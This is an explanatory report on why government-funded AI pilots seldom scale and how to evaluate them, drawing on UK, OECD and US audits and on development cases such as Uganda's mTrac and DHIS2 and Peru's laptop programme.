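# Why state-funded AI pilots fail to scale, and how to evaluate them

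## What a pilot is for and what counts as scaling

State-funded AI pilots are small, temporary trials that governments pay for before deciding whether to use an AI system widely. A tax office may try a chatbot on one group of callers, or a hospital may let software draft letters on two wards. Officials run these trials because a mistake does far less damage in three offices than in three hundred. Few of the trials become a lasting part of a public service. Whether that is a problem depends on how each one ended and what its sponsors learned.

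*Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of British policy pilots for the Cabinet Office, distinguishes two purposes. Officials run an impact pilot to test whether a policy has the effect they want, and a process pilot to find the best way to deliver it. Many pilots do both. For the tax chatbot, the impact question is whether callers get the right answer more often than they do now, and the process questions include whether the software can read the office's old records.

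### From pilot to system change

A pilot is a small-scale, time-limited use of a system, run to inform a decision about wider use. Jowell would have reserved the word for "rigorous early evaluations of a policy (or some of its elements)" that finish while officials can still change course. The broader definition has the advantage of including trials without a serious evaluation, which Jowell's would exclude and which most need explaining.

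English town planning offers an example. When a homeowner applies to build an extension, officers at the local planning authority, usually the council, check whether the house is in a conservation area or whether an order protects a tree in the garden. Much of that information is in paper maps, scanned PDFs and microfiche, according to MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2025), a post by the housing ministry's digital team. The team and the government's in-house AI incubator built Extract, a tool that turns these documents into data that planning software can read. Twenty planning authorities piloted it before its national release, according to MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026).

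Scale-up is the extension of a piloted system to most of its intended users or offices, on a regular budget. In June 2026 the ministry opened Extract to every planning authority in England, free of charge (MHCLG Digital, *Extract is here*, 2026). This goes a long way towards scale-up, but use and funding still need to be checked. A council may have access to the tool and still pay someone to trace boundaries by hand. If councils pay nothing, central government pays, and the scale-up is complete only when that cost has become an ordinary budget line. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) recommended central funding to take a few proven pilots to national reach. Such a fund can pay for a national rollout, but somebody has to take over the cost when it closes.

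System change is a change in budgets, rules, roles or routine practice that lasts after the pilot money ends. In planning, councils would stop budgeting for manual conversion, and new rules might require every new conservation area to exist as usable data from its first day. Officers would routinely check boundaries on a screen. Software firms would build products on the data, much of which their tools cannot reach today, as MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2026) explains. The survival of the tool is a poor measure of system change. Councils may hardly need the Extract tool once they have converted their backlog, and the lasting gain would be the data and the new routines. A tool can also be in use everywhere while the old routines continue.

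The vocabulary varies between fields, which causes confusion. WHO's *Scaling innovations in public health systems* (2026) uses "scaling" only for efforts to spread a tested innovation "on a lasting basis". It calls growth to new places and groups "scaling out", which is close to scale-up as defined above. It calls changes in policy, rules or laws "scaling up", which is a kind of system change, and changes in values and beliefs "scaling deep". The University of Melbourne's *Scaling up a policy or intervention* outlines an approach in which the matching terms are "horizontal" scaling for expansion and "vertical" scaling for institutionalisation.

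### Four ways a pilot can end

A pilot is **expanded with good evidence** when the government learns that the system works well enough to justify its cost, and then extends it. Britain's Education Maintenance Allowance, a payment to teenagers who stayed in education, came close to this. Officials introduced it in some areas, compared them with matched areas without it, and later extended it to the whole country, although Jowell notes that ministers had more or less settled on the policy beforehand. The UK government's *Test and Learn*, guidance of May 2026 for officials who try out policies, advises matching the rigour of a test to the money at stake and the harm a wrong decision could do. A tool that tidies up meeting notes can therefore be expanded on weaker evidence than one that helps decide who receives a benefit.

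**Some pilots are expanded without good evidence**, because the decision to expand comes before the results or despite them. England's Individual Budgets pilots let people who needed social care help decide how to spend the money for it. The evaluators had planned a randomised trial across 13 sites. In October 2006, the government announced a national roll-out. Ettelt and Mays (2014), in *Policy piloting as policy learning*, report that the announcement confused the sites and undermined the evaluation. A system expanded this way may still be good, but nobody knows whether it is, and any flaws now affect the whole country.

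**Stopped for good reason.** The system did not help, cost too much, did harm, or lost out to something better. Jowell recommended that governments treat a pilot that exposes a flawed policy as a success, since it may have prevented a larger and more expensive embarrassment. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the British government's manual on evaluation, makes a similar point about whole policies, noting that one that ministers abandon can still teach others which mistakes to avoid. The reason for stopping can also come from outside the pilot. The Earnings Top-Up, a British pilot of the 1990s for low-paid workers, ended after an election because the new government preferred other measures, but it still helped officials design later policies. Many policies take time to settle, however, and a trial that closes too early can make a sound idea look like a failure.

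A **stalled** pilot ends or drifts on without a decision to expand, change or stop. The grant runs out, the official who championed the system changes jobs, or the supplier keeps extending the trial licence by another year. Sometimes the delay is deliberate. Jowell describes pilots that let ministers kick a controversial decision into the "long grass". The usual remedy is to set a decision rule before anyone knows the results, specifying which findings will lead to expansion, revision or stopping. The UK government recommends setting these criteria in advance partly because teams grow attached to projects they have already spent time and effort on. A decision to revise counts too, and means running the pilot again.

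Drift can also affect safety. In the United States, the White House budget office, OMB, requires federal agencies to follow minimum risk practices, such as testing before deployment, when they use AI in decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Pilots are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration", if the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, and if, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. Even then, the agency must apply the practices where practicable. The exemption is reasonable for a short trial, but if nobody enforces an end date, the pilot could keep affecting people without all the required safeguards.

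Of these four endings, only expansion without good evidence and stalling are failures of evaluation or decision. In the other two, the government acted on something it had learned, or at least on a sound reason. A low scaling rate is therefore not bad in itself. Suppose a ministry pilots 100 systems, of which 20 are worth having everywhere. If it evaluates perfectly and decides promptly, it expands those 20 and stops the other 80, so its scaling rate is 20 per cent. A second ministry with the same 100 systems expands 60 of them. Its rate is three times as high, but at least 40 of the systems it expanded are not worth having everywhere. A third ministry expands the right 20 but never decides what to do with the other 80, and its scaling rate is the same as the first ministry's.

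The UK's Government Digital Service makes a version of this argument about its own portfolio of AI projects in *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025). It says that some projects will never reach full use, "by design", and promises to halt weak ones quickly. The argument is sound, but a government can use it to excuse any number of abandoned projects, so it holds only where someone can show why each one stopped.

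Official records often don't show whether a pilot collapsed or was stopped for good reason. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), most federal agencies list their AI uses at one of four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. The form asks for a pilot's start date, but not its planned end date or why an agency retired a system. An agency must list a retired system in one inventory and can then leave it out. Readers can therefore spot a pilot that has run suspiciously long, but can't tell why one ended. Surveys and audits that count projects still in pilot have a similar weakness, because they mix new trials with stalled ones. In June 2026, for instance, Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils were testing a separate planning prototype that summarises householders' applications and gives officers an initial assessment, according to the UK government's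 *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. That trial was at an early stage, so counting it as a failure to scale would be a mistake.

### Three kinds of initiative

Governments pay for AI initiatives of three broad kinds, and success looks different in each.

AI in services to the public is AI that people outside government deal with directly. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes a plan for an optional assistant that would deal with several agencies on a person's behalf. Ministers asked leading AI companies to help build it, starting with a prototype over six to twelve months. The test of such a system is whether people get the right help, including those who struggle with it or refuse to use it.

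Some AI tools, such as Extract and Consult, are used by officials rather than the public. *Innovation and prototyping*, from the UK government, says that Consult, which helps with public consultations, will be offered to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Evaluators of these tools tend to look at hours saved and the quality of the work. The public benefits only if the office uses the saved hours well, which is an extra step that can fail. The line between the two kinds of tool is not sharp. The prototype in Barnet, Camden and Dorset is for officials, but an officer who relies on its assessment may decide a homeowner's application differently.

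Programmes for AI safety or shared AI resources scale differently. In these programmes, the state pays for research into how to test AI systems and prevent harm, or gives researchers and firms computing power and data that they could not easily obtain alone. The UK government's 2025 plan, for example, proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI, whose offer to AI companies would include computing sites and access to valuable public data sets. Such a programme scales when it gets a regular budget and reaches most of the people who could use it, rather than when it is rolled out from office to office. It changes the system when, for example, a regulator adopts a publicly funded safety test as routine.

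### Terms for judging the evidence

In June 2026, MHCLG relayed a press forecast that Extract would save the average council about 255 hours of manual work. To check this, an evaluator needs to estimate what would have happened without Extract, which specialists call the counterfactual. Counting staff hours before and after the tool arrives is not enough, because hours may fall for other reasons, such as fewer old maps left to convert, a new manager or better scanners. The evaluator can estimate the counterfactual from a comparison group of similar people or offices without the system, and compare their results with those of the offices that have it.

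The "similar" part of that definition is hard to satisfy. Councils that volunteer for a pilot probably have keener staff and better computers than the rest, and might have saved time without the tool. A randomised trial deals with this by choosing at random who gets the tool. For example, an evaluator could draw lots among 40 councils, so that 20 get the tool now and 20 carry on as before. Keen and reluctant councils then tend to spread evenly across the two groups, so the evaluator can attribute a difference in hours to the tool. Jowell adds that the groups must be large enough. With only four councils, two in each group, the two best-run councils would end up in the same group one time in three. Evaluators can also draw lots among individual people, or among units such as schools and hospitals.

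Internal validity is the degree to which a study gives the right answer about its own participants, such as whether the tool caused the difference in these 40 councils. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, places, times, deliverers or scales. A study can have strong internal validity and weak external validity. For example, the trial councils may have had tidy archives, and the tool's own engineers may have answered every query within the hour. After scale-up, councils use the tool under routine conditions, meaning with their ordinary staff, budget, data and support, and some have boxes of faded handwriting. The UK government makes the same distinction in its guidance, noting that a trial under controlled conditions can show that something "can work" before anyone knows whether it will work elsewhere.

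The timing of an evaluation also matters, because a national launch removes the comparison group. Every planning authority in England now has access to Extract, so no councils without it are left to compare. A staggered roll-out keeps a comparison group for longer, because evaluators can compare offices that have the system with those still waiting for it.

Evaluators can learn from a comparison how much changed, but often not much about why. To understand the causes, they write down a theory of change, which sets out the chain from activities to outcomes and the assumptions each link depends on. For Extract, it might run as follows.

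1. Councils feed their old documents into the tool. This assumes that they can find them and spare someone to do it.
2. The tool produces accurate data, and officers catch its errors. This assumes that they check the output against the original map.
3. The data reaches the software that applicants and officers use, which assumes compatible formats.
4. Applicants see the restrictions on a site before they apply, and send in fewer faulty applications.
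5. Officers spend the time they save on deciding cases, and homeowners get their answers sooner.

A randomised trial that measured only staff hours could find a large saving at the second step even if nothing changed for homeowners at the fifth. Writing out the chain helps the evaluator see which links to check. Theory-based evaluation tests each link against evidence, often without a comparison group. This makes it especially important for national safety programmes and shared computing schemes, where a country may have only one programme and nothing similar to compare it with.

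## How many public AI projects get past the pilot, from surveys and audits

Nobody knows what share of public AI pilots scale up. Governments and researchers have published project lists, audits and surveys of officials, but nearly all cover a single point in time, and their results differ widely.

### Two lists of government AI

The European Commission's observatory, Public Sector Tech Watch, collects examples of AI in government. Of the nearly 1,500 uses on its list, 58 per cent were planned, in development or in pilot. In a database for Latin America and the Caribbean, by contrast, 70 per cent of uses were already implemented. Both figures appear in *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, part of a 2025 OECD report.

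The OECD thinks differences in how the data were collected probably explain why Latin American ministries appear much better than European ones at finishing the AI projects they start. Governments supplied much of the European information, and officials could include trials that no outsider had heard of. Researchers built the Latin American database from public sources. A ministry will usually announce a chatbot when it opens to the public, but it may say nothing about one that is still being planned or one it dropped after three months.

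Most of the cases in the OECD's own collection had also got past a small pilot, partly because the OECD tended to choose cases with plenty of public information. Lists of projects can also miss established systems. A tax office may have used a fraud-scoring model for so long that nobody thinks to report it as AI, which makes the government look less advanced than it is.

Even a complete list of projects would not give a success rate, because it would include pilots that are still running. If a government starts 10 year-long pilots in its first year, 20 in its second and 40 in its third, and adopts every one when it ends, then just before the end of the third year it has 30 systems in use and 40 in pilot. That leaves 57 per cent of the list unfinished, although no pilot has failed. If the government had started no pilots in the third year, that share would be zero.

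A system that only one office uses every day counts as implemented, even though it has not scaled up. Most of the implemented systems that the OECD examined had not spread beyond the offices or processes where they began, though some were never meant to. The European data do not cover whether systems spread.

The share of implemented projects in the European list has risen in recent rounds of data collection. The OECD expected more projects to have been implemented by now, because most government projects use older, well-understood techniques rather than the newest generative AI (systems that write text or produce images). It bases this judgement on years of working with governments, and says the question needs more research.

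### Few governments measure the results

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 10 of 36 countries had measured the impact of any government AI use. One study of one system, before or after launch, was enough to count. Half of the countries said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings or efficiency, so at least eight say they rely on such evidence without reporting an impact study. They may be using suppliers' forecasts or results from elsewhere. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, and Germany and the United States did not take part.

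The weakness predates AI and appears in digital projects generally. The OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale* (2026) reports that 31 of 36 countries track the progress of their digital projects, mostly by checking milestones and spending. Only nine carry out cost-benefit analysis after completion, about the same share as in 2023. The survey asked whether the leading digital agency had done any such analysis, so the result doesn't show what share of projects are evaluated. A country with one study counts as a yes, and one where only the finance ministry does them could count as a no.

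Figures for individual projects are rarer. The OECD's 2025 report quotes a British government finding that only 8 per cent of AI projects show measurable benefits and 16 per cent show forecast costs. Many of the other 92 per cent may have helped, but officials would have had little evidence for deciding whether to expand them.

### American states and British departments

In 2026, Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, rated the American states on their use of AI. Nearly every state had launched a pilot, but only a few had built AI into large-scale work across agencies, according to GovTech's *Nearly All States Have Piloted AI but Value Is Unclear* (2026). Seven states had an "established" way of measuring public value. These ratings can't be turned into a failure rate for pilots, because they rate whole states, and a state with one small trial has "piloted AI"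 just as much as a state with fifty.

Britain has the longest record of such surveys and audits. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, surveyed departments and other public bodies in autumn 2023 for its report *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 that replied, 37 per cent had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them, and 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. About a third of all respondents were both using AI and exploring more uses, so a body with pilots under way was not necessarily stuck at the pilot stage.

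The auditors left out simple rule-based automation, AI that comes built into ordinary software, and officials' own use of public AI tools. That last category may be large. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) describes a survey of 1,265 civil servants by Re:State, a British think tank. Thirty per cent used AI at work, and 59 per cent of those, or about 18 per cent of all respondents, at least sometimes used tools that their department had not supplied. A department could truthfully report that it had deployed nothing while hundreds of its staff used AI every week. The survey can't show whether they used it well or safely, but it suggests that a lack of staff interest is not what holds official projects back.

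In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises public spending, took up the auditors' findings. It concluded in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had "no systematic mechanism" for bringing together lessons from pilots, and that there were few examples of successful adoption at scale. The first conclusion is firmer, because MPs can find out whether a mechanism exists by asking the officials who would run it. The committee based the second on the auditors' survey, officials' testimony and written submissions, and did not trace how each pilot had ended. That October it again described adoption as "uneven", according to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025).

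Progress since then has been slow. In May 2026 the committee published DSIT's reply, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which moved most of the outstanding deadlines. A method for measuring the cost of old IT slipped from January to autumn 2026, and work on a framework for buying AI slipped from January to September. DSIT counted the recommendation on skills as complete, but the committee wrote again in June, and the department's top official replied in July (Mian, 2026).

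DSIT also closed several of its own pilots, including Redbox, which summarised policy papers, and Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026). The minister said the pilots had shown that AI could make offices more efficient, but that widely available products had overtaken several of them. If so, DSIT had good reason to stop those pilots.

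### Where "80 per cent" and "95 per cent" come from

An often-repeated estimate is that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for projects without AI. The OECD's 2025 report repeats it in a passage about government pilots, so it could be mistaken for a finding about government. The OECD's source is *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 study from the American research organisation RAND, which attributes the figure to other people's estimates. RAND's researchers interviewed 65 people from industry and academia about why AI projects go wrong. Such interviews can identify reasons for failure, such as unsuitable data, but they can't produce a failure rate because nobody drew a sample of projects and counted how many failed.

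In *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, Kahn (2022) mentions surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate of their AI projects between 83 and 92 per cent. The article profiles an executive whose firm sells AI software and promises results within 30 days. Because the surveys collected opinions about business projects, they are no basis for a failure rate in government.

The 95 per cent figure comes from a 2025 report on generative AI in business by Project NANDA, a research group at MIT. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, went back to the report's numbers and found that 60 per cent of the organisations surveyed had looked into custom AI tools, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had put one into use. The 95 per cent reported in headlines as the share of companies' pilots that were failing therefore includes the 80 per cent of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among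 those that did, one in four had a tool in use, and some of the others may still have been testing.

The figure still circulates in other forms. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026), a paper from a technology services firm, gives it as the share of pilots with no measurable effect on profit and loss. That is a different test, because a tool can be in daily use without anyone having measured what it earns. The paper also models projects dropping out over six stages, with a similarly small share left at the end. This is weak support for the figure, because the drop-out rates are illustrative and the result depends heavily on them. If 60 per cent of projects pass each stage, fewer than 5 per cent pass all six, but if 80 per cent pass each stage, about 26 per cent do.

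A 2024 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by the OECD, is more useful because it covers experiments that took place. Among the government and business leaders surveyed in 14 countries, "a significant number" reported moving fewer than a third of their generative AI experiments into full production. The result still depends on leaders' own accounts, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining experiments deserved to go further.

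### The barriers officials name

The same obstacles come up in almost every survey and inquiry.

| Barrier | What officials or auditors reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 70% of 87 British public bodies struggled to recruit or keep staff with AI skills | National Audit Office |
| Data | 62% of the same bodies named access to good data as a barrier | Public Accounts Committee |
| Old IT | 21 of the 72 highest-risk old systems had no money for repairs | Public Accounts Committee |
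| Procurement | Purchasing teams were unsure whether they could buy AI models through existing cloud contracts | Hill |
| Cost | 67% of British officials in a survey by the software firm SAS named cost and budget limits | OECD |
| Proof of results | 78% of government leaders in Deloitte's survey struggled to measure the impact of generative AI | OECD |

Some of this agreement arises because the auditors' report, the MPs' report and the OECD's all take the 70 per cent figure for skills from the same survey. The order of the barriers also varies with who runs the survey. Skills came first in a five-country survey by the software company Salesforce, while cost came first in the SAS survey.

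A more serious problem is that a barrier people name may not be what prevents deployment. In the British survey, 32 bodies had deployed AI and 55 had not. Suppose that 22 of the bodies that had deployed AI and 39 of those that had not named skills as a barrier. That would be about 70 per cent of each group, so the shortage could not explain why one group had deployed AI and the other had not. Evaluators need this comparison, which an overall percentage doesn't provide. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a department may start hiring AI specialists only after it has decided to expand a system.

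Barriers also overlap. A department without its own specialists hires contractors, who can cost three or four times as much per person as permanent staff, according to British government figures quoted by the OECD. In a survey, that department's officials might name cost as the obstacle when the underlying problem is a lack of skills.

Cost is perhaps the easiest barrier to explain. Tax authorities told the OECD that small pilots are cheap and easy, but that costs can rise steeply as use spreads. At 30 dollars per user per month, licences for a six-month trial with 7,600 staff cost about 1.4 million dollars, while licences for 100,000 staff would cost 36 million dollars a year. A department might pay for the trial from an innovation fund, but it would need to cover the wider rollout from its regular budget. A good pilot could therefore stop for lack of money, though these figures don't show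 how often that happens.

To test whether a barrier keeps pilots from scaling, someone would have to change only that barrier in some places and compare the results with those elsewhere. For instance, if half the departments received money to repair old systems a year before the rest, evaluators could check whether that half extended more of its pilots that year.

### Following the same pilots over time

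The OECD looked for updates on AI uses it had described in earlier publications and found few. Most research into whether a system is still running depends on press coverage, government announcements, blog posts and presentations, or on trying the product if it is public. Lists of AI uses go out of date quickly. The OECD's 2026 chapter on AI presents Parlex, a British tool for searching parliamentary debates, as an example of AI in policymaking, but by May 2026 DSIT had closed it along with Redbox and Caddy.

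The evidence still lacks a study that follows a fixed set of pilots to their end. A government could list every AI pilot that began in 2027, with its planned end date, and record each year which had been expanded, revised, stopped or left running without a decision, and why. Stopped pilots would have to stay on the list, because removing them would make the results look better than they were. Only three OECD countries (Australia, Canada and Estonia) require agencies to report their AI uses to a central list, so in most places researchers would have to contact each agency directly. The OECD recommends following pilots over time in this way, but warns that it takes more time and money than collecting what governments have already published.

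## Case records of digital pilots in developing countries

Digital projects in poorer countries have a longer record than state-funded AI projects. Many began fifteen or twenty years ago, so researchers can find out what became of them. Specialists call the field ICT4D (information and communication technologies for development). The cases below involve text messages, databases and school laptops rather than AI, but their sponsors faced the same problem of expanding from a few sites to a whole country.

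### Uganda's pilots and the moratorium

From about 2008, aid organisations and researchers in Uganda tested many uses of mobile phones in health care (mHealth). A project might give a handful of village health workers phones and an app for reporting when a clinic ran out of malaria drugs. Teams tended to build their own software, so their data were incompatible. In *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, McCann (2012), then a technology specialist at UNICEF Uganda, imagines one team tracking drug shortages in Moroto with Samsung phones and another doing the same in Gulu with BlackBerries, and doubts that the two could share data. At the time, one of the health ministry's IT staff was moving dozens of old databases into a single national system.

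The projects also took up officials' time. Requests for support soon overwhelmed the ministry, according to *Fending Off 'Pilotitis' in Global Tech* (Wilson, 2016). Frustrated donors and officials gave the name "pilotitis" to the proliferation of small projects that work in one place and never become part of the national service.

Accounts differ on how many pilots Uganda had, mainly because they count different things. The World Bank's *ICTs to transform health in Africa* reports "more than 50" eHealth pilots (electronic health tools of any kind) on a map of the country. This is apparently the UNICEF map that *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* (Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018) dates to 2010. Wilson's "as many as 80" refers to NGOs that were all testing phone services for the public at the same time. One NGO can run several pilots, and several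 NGOs can share one, so the two figures may well be compatible. *Scaling Up mHealth* (Tomlinson, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 2013) gives a smaller number, reporting that about 23 of 36 mHealth initiatives (64 per cent) in 2008 and 2009 did not get past the pilot phase, though some of those projects may have deserved to stop.

In January 2012 the ministry halted all new eHealth projects. Zere, writing for the Ugandan organisation CEHURD, explains that the halt was to last until the ministry had written policy guidelines, but projects could still go ahead with official approval. *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) reports that future projects had to exchange data with other systems, be sustainable, and comply with existing cyber laws and the ministry's data requirements. A reply under McCann's article, apparently from McCann, adds that projects had to be able to send their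 data to DHIS2, the ministry's national database, but could choose their own phones and apps.

Officials gave several reasons. The ministry's permanent secretary, Asuman Lukwago, said in an interview quoted by HealthWorks Collective that some of the projects were "duplicating what is already there". The ministry also wanted better value from public and donor money, according to *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment*. Zere mentions unresolved legal questions such as data protection.

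The moratorium did not solve the problem permanently. ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) describes a health ministry trying again to end pilotitis, with data isolated in separate systems and partners reluctant to connect theirs to the national ones. It also notes that this was not the first time the government had announced a moratorium.

### How mTrac became a government system

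mTrac was one of the few systems that the ministry allowed to expand during the moratorium. It had begun as a pilot that the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics, a non-profit, ran in two districts in 2009 and 2010. Each week, health workers text in figures on disease outbreaks, malaria treatment and drug stocks from their own phones. The messages go to a central database, district staff check and correct them, and the approved figures pass into DHIS2. A report of cholera, for instance, immediately alerts district and national officials. The public can also text a free, anonymous hotline to report an absent nurse or stolen medicine.

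mTrac expanded quickly, from about 1,000 facilities in 28 districts in March 2012 to every government health facility in all 112 districts a year later. By June 2015 it had reached about 4,400 facilities, including most private and charitable ones.

mTrac's design explains part of this. It used the ministry's existing weekly form and phones that health workers already owned, so officials did not have to give up a system of their own. Government ownership also mattered. *Taking mHealth Solutions to Scale* (Franz-Vasdeki, Pratt and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's sponsors handed it over to the government in December 2011, and that a government-led committee, chaired by the national drug supplier, then ran it. UNICEF and WHO gave technical support.

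Money and timing may have mattered just as much. In 2011 DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, proposed expanding mTrac nationwide within a year, and donors paid most of the initial cost of 4.5 million dollars, about 1,000 dollars for each of the 4,400 facilities. The proposal and the handover both came before the moratorium, so the ministry had already committed to mTrac. The moratorium kept new rivals away, but the ministry did not use it to choose mTrac from 50 competing pilots.

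mTrac also reached every district before there was proof that it improved health care. Franz-Vasdeki and colleagues, writing after the expansion, described its impact as not yet known. Later figures are encouraging. Huang and colleagues report that stock-outs of the main malaria drugs fell from 25 to 14 per cent over 18 months, and that the share of facilities sending the weekly report rose from around 50 to 68 per cent during 2015. Abdi, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, point out that these are before-and-after figures without a control group. Stock-outs also fall when a country buys more drugs, so the drop may not be due to mTrac.

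mTrac scaled up in reach but only partly in budget. The ministry took over the internet connections and software maintenance, but not the cost of the text messages. mTrac was still one of the ministry's main health data systems in 2019, according to *Establishing spatially-enabled health registry systems using implicit spatial data pools*.

### The design–reality gap

Richard Heeks's *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) is the best-known attempt to explain such outcomes in general terms. It sorts projects into three groups. In a total failure, the government either never puts the system into use or abandons it immediately after doing so. A partial failure misses its major goals or has significant unwanted effects. In a success, most of the groups involved reach their major goals without such effects.

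*Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes Heeks's estimate that 35 per cent of government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50 per cent were partial failures and 15 per cent were successes. These figures are one expert's estimates from more than twenty years ago and do not come from a representative sample. The round numbers suggest that they are imprecise. The claim that 85 per cent "fail" also depends on counting partial failures, which could include a system that thousands of people use every day but that missed one of its main goals. A pilot that officials sensibly drop after poor results would count as a total failure.

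The explanation is more useful than the percentages. Every design contains assumptions about the place where people will use it, such as what records staff keep, what they want and who can repair a server. Heeks argues that the further these assumptions are from the facts, the more likely the project is to fail. An assessor compares the assumptions with the facts on seven dimensions, scores each gap from 0 to 10, and adds up the scores. The comparison for mTrac, using the facts that Huang and colleagues report, looks roughly like this.

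| Dimension | Gap between mTrac's design and Ugandan reality |
|---|---|
| Information | Small. The system asked for figures that the ministry's weekly form already required. |
| Technology | Medium. Health workers had phones, but districts needed computers and modems, and power cuts hit both the districts and the ministry. |
| Processes | Small to medium. A text replaced the old way of sending the report, but staff still had to compile the figures from other documents. |
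| Objectives and values | Large for some staff. The hotline exposed theft, extortion and absence from work. |
| Staffing and skills | Large. The ministry lacked experts, and each change to the system meant another round of training and a temporary fall in reporting. |
| Management systems and structures | Medium. Districts already answered for their results, but private clinics had little reason to report on time, and the ministry had to reorganise a unit to run the system. |
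| Other resources (time and money) | Large. Donors paid most of the start-up costs, and the ministry did not take on the text messages. |

A project can narrow the gap between a system and the institution using it by changing either one. mTrac's designers fitted the system to the existing form, and the ministry later changed its own structure to fit the system. Village volunteers had also begun to text in their drug stocks, but the national supply chain could not respond to the shortages they reported. Neither kind of change was possible there, so that part of mTrac went on hold.

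The exercise gives managers a good list of questions, but it does not predict outcomes well. mTrac had large gaps on three of the seven dimensions and still went national. Adding up the scores treats every gap as equally dangerous, although a single gap could cause a project to fail even if it scores well on the other six dimensions. The size of a gap also depends on whom the assessor asks. For example, the hotline suited patients much better than it suited a clinic manager who was selling drugs that were supposed to be free.

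### DHIS2 and the long run

DHIS2, the database that receives mTrac's figures, has lasted much longer than most of the pilots around it. Developers in South Africa built the first version in 1996 with support from the University of Oslo, and all the country's health districts were using it by 2001. Forty-seven countries used the software by 2017.

DHIS2 is free and open source, so a ministry can adapt it without paying for licences, and an improvement made in one country can be used in the others. Programmers in Vietnam, India, Tanzania and elsewhere work on it. A ministry that adopts it can also learn from people who have already introduced it elsewhere. *Strengthening district-based health reporting through the district health management information software system* describes how Uganda did this. The University of Oslo customised the software, and Uganda adopted it in January 2011. Six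 months later, a Ugandan team attended a regional course in Tanzania and recorded what earlier adopters had learned to do, which was to try the adapted system in a few districts, train the trainers first, expand in phases, and bring in data from the old systems.

Uganda piloted the DHIS2 reporting software in four districts and extended it to all the others by July 2012, holding 35 workshops for 972 users, according to *Timeliness and completeness of weekly surveillance data reporting on epidemic prone diseases*. This was a process pilot: other countries had already shown that the software could run a national reporting system, so Uganda only needed to find out how to introduce it. By the 2012/13 financial year, the completeness of monthly outpatient reports had risen from 36 to 85 per cent, and that of inpatient reports from 21 to 56 per cent.

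Two decades after it began, DHIS2 still relied on donors, including the Norwegian and American governments and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The network has shared the cost and made it steadier, but has not removed it. The spread of the software is also weak evidence of how well people use it. Huang and colleagues cite a study in South Africa, where DHIS2 has its longest history, which found that 64 per cent of health facility staff had poor numerical skills.

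### Peru's laptops

Peru had the opposite problem to Uganda's. From 2008 its government bought more than 800,000 laptops, at around 200 dollars each, before anyone had good evidence that they helped children learn. One Laptop per Child, an American non-profit, had designed the cheap, sturdy machines for children in poor countries, believing they would learn by exploring the laptops for themselves.

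*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised evaluation of 319 rural primary schools during the roll-out of a laptop programme. After about 15 months, the schools with the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others. Their pupils used computers much more, both at school and at home, but test scores in mathematics and language did not improve measurably, and neither did enrolment. The pupils did make some gains on tests of general mental skills, such as completing visual patterns and naming words quickly.

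*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether benefits would appear after more than 15 months, once teachers had had time to change their lessons. It used ten years of administrative records on 531 rural schools from the same randomised programme. It found no significant effect on schools' academic results, and some evidence that fewer pupils moved up through the grades on time. Pupils who had been offered laptops were no more likely to finish secondary school or go to university. They were better at using computers, but the earlier gains in general mental skills did not show up in the long-run survey. Their teachers had received some training but made little use of the laptops in class.

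Together, the two studies show where the programme's theory of change failed. The laptops arrived and children used them, but the extra use did not improve learning in school subjects. A trial in a few hundred schools before the main purchase could have given the government the same short-term result in time to change the plan.

### How far to trust the cases

Peru's evaluation had a comparison group, but most of the other evidence comes from cases that someone chose to write up after learning the outcome. Hindsight is a risk here because every project has some gaps between its design and reality, and an assessor who knows that a project collapsed can easily find one. Lessa, Negash and Belachew tried to avoid this in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success* by applying Heeks's method midway through a land records project in an Ethiopian city. They found that the system made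 records quicker to retrieve, but that the city had only partly introduced it and officials sometimes bypassed it for personal gain. However, they already regarded the project as a partial failure when they chose it. A proper test would score a hundred projects at the start and compare the scores with what happened later.

ICTworks' *ICT4D Pilotitis Causes and Remedies Framework* (2024) summarises a review of 25 papers that traces pilotitis to four groups of causes: local conditions, resources, business models and design–reality gaps. These causes are plausible, but, like the barriers that officials name in surveys, they explain little unless they were less common among the projects that spread, and several well-known successes had the same supposed defects.

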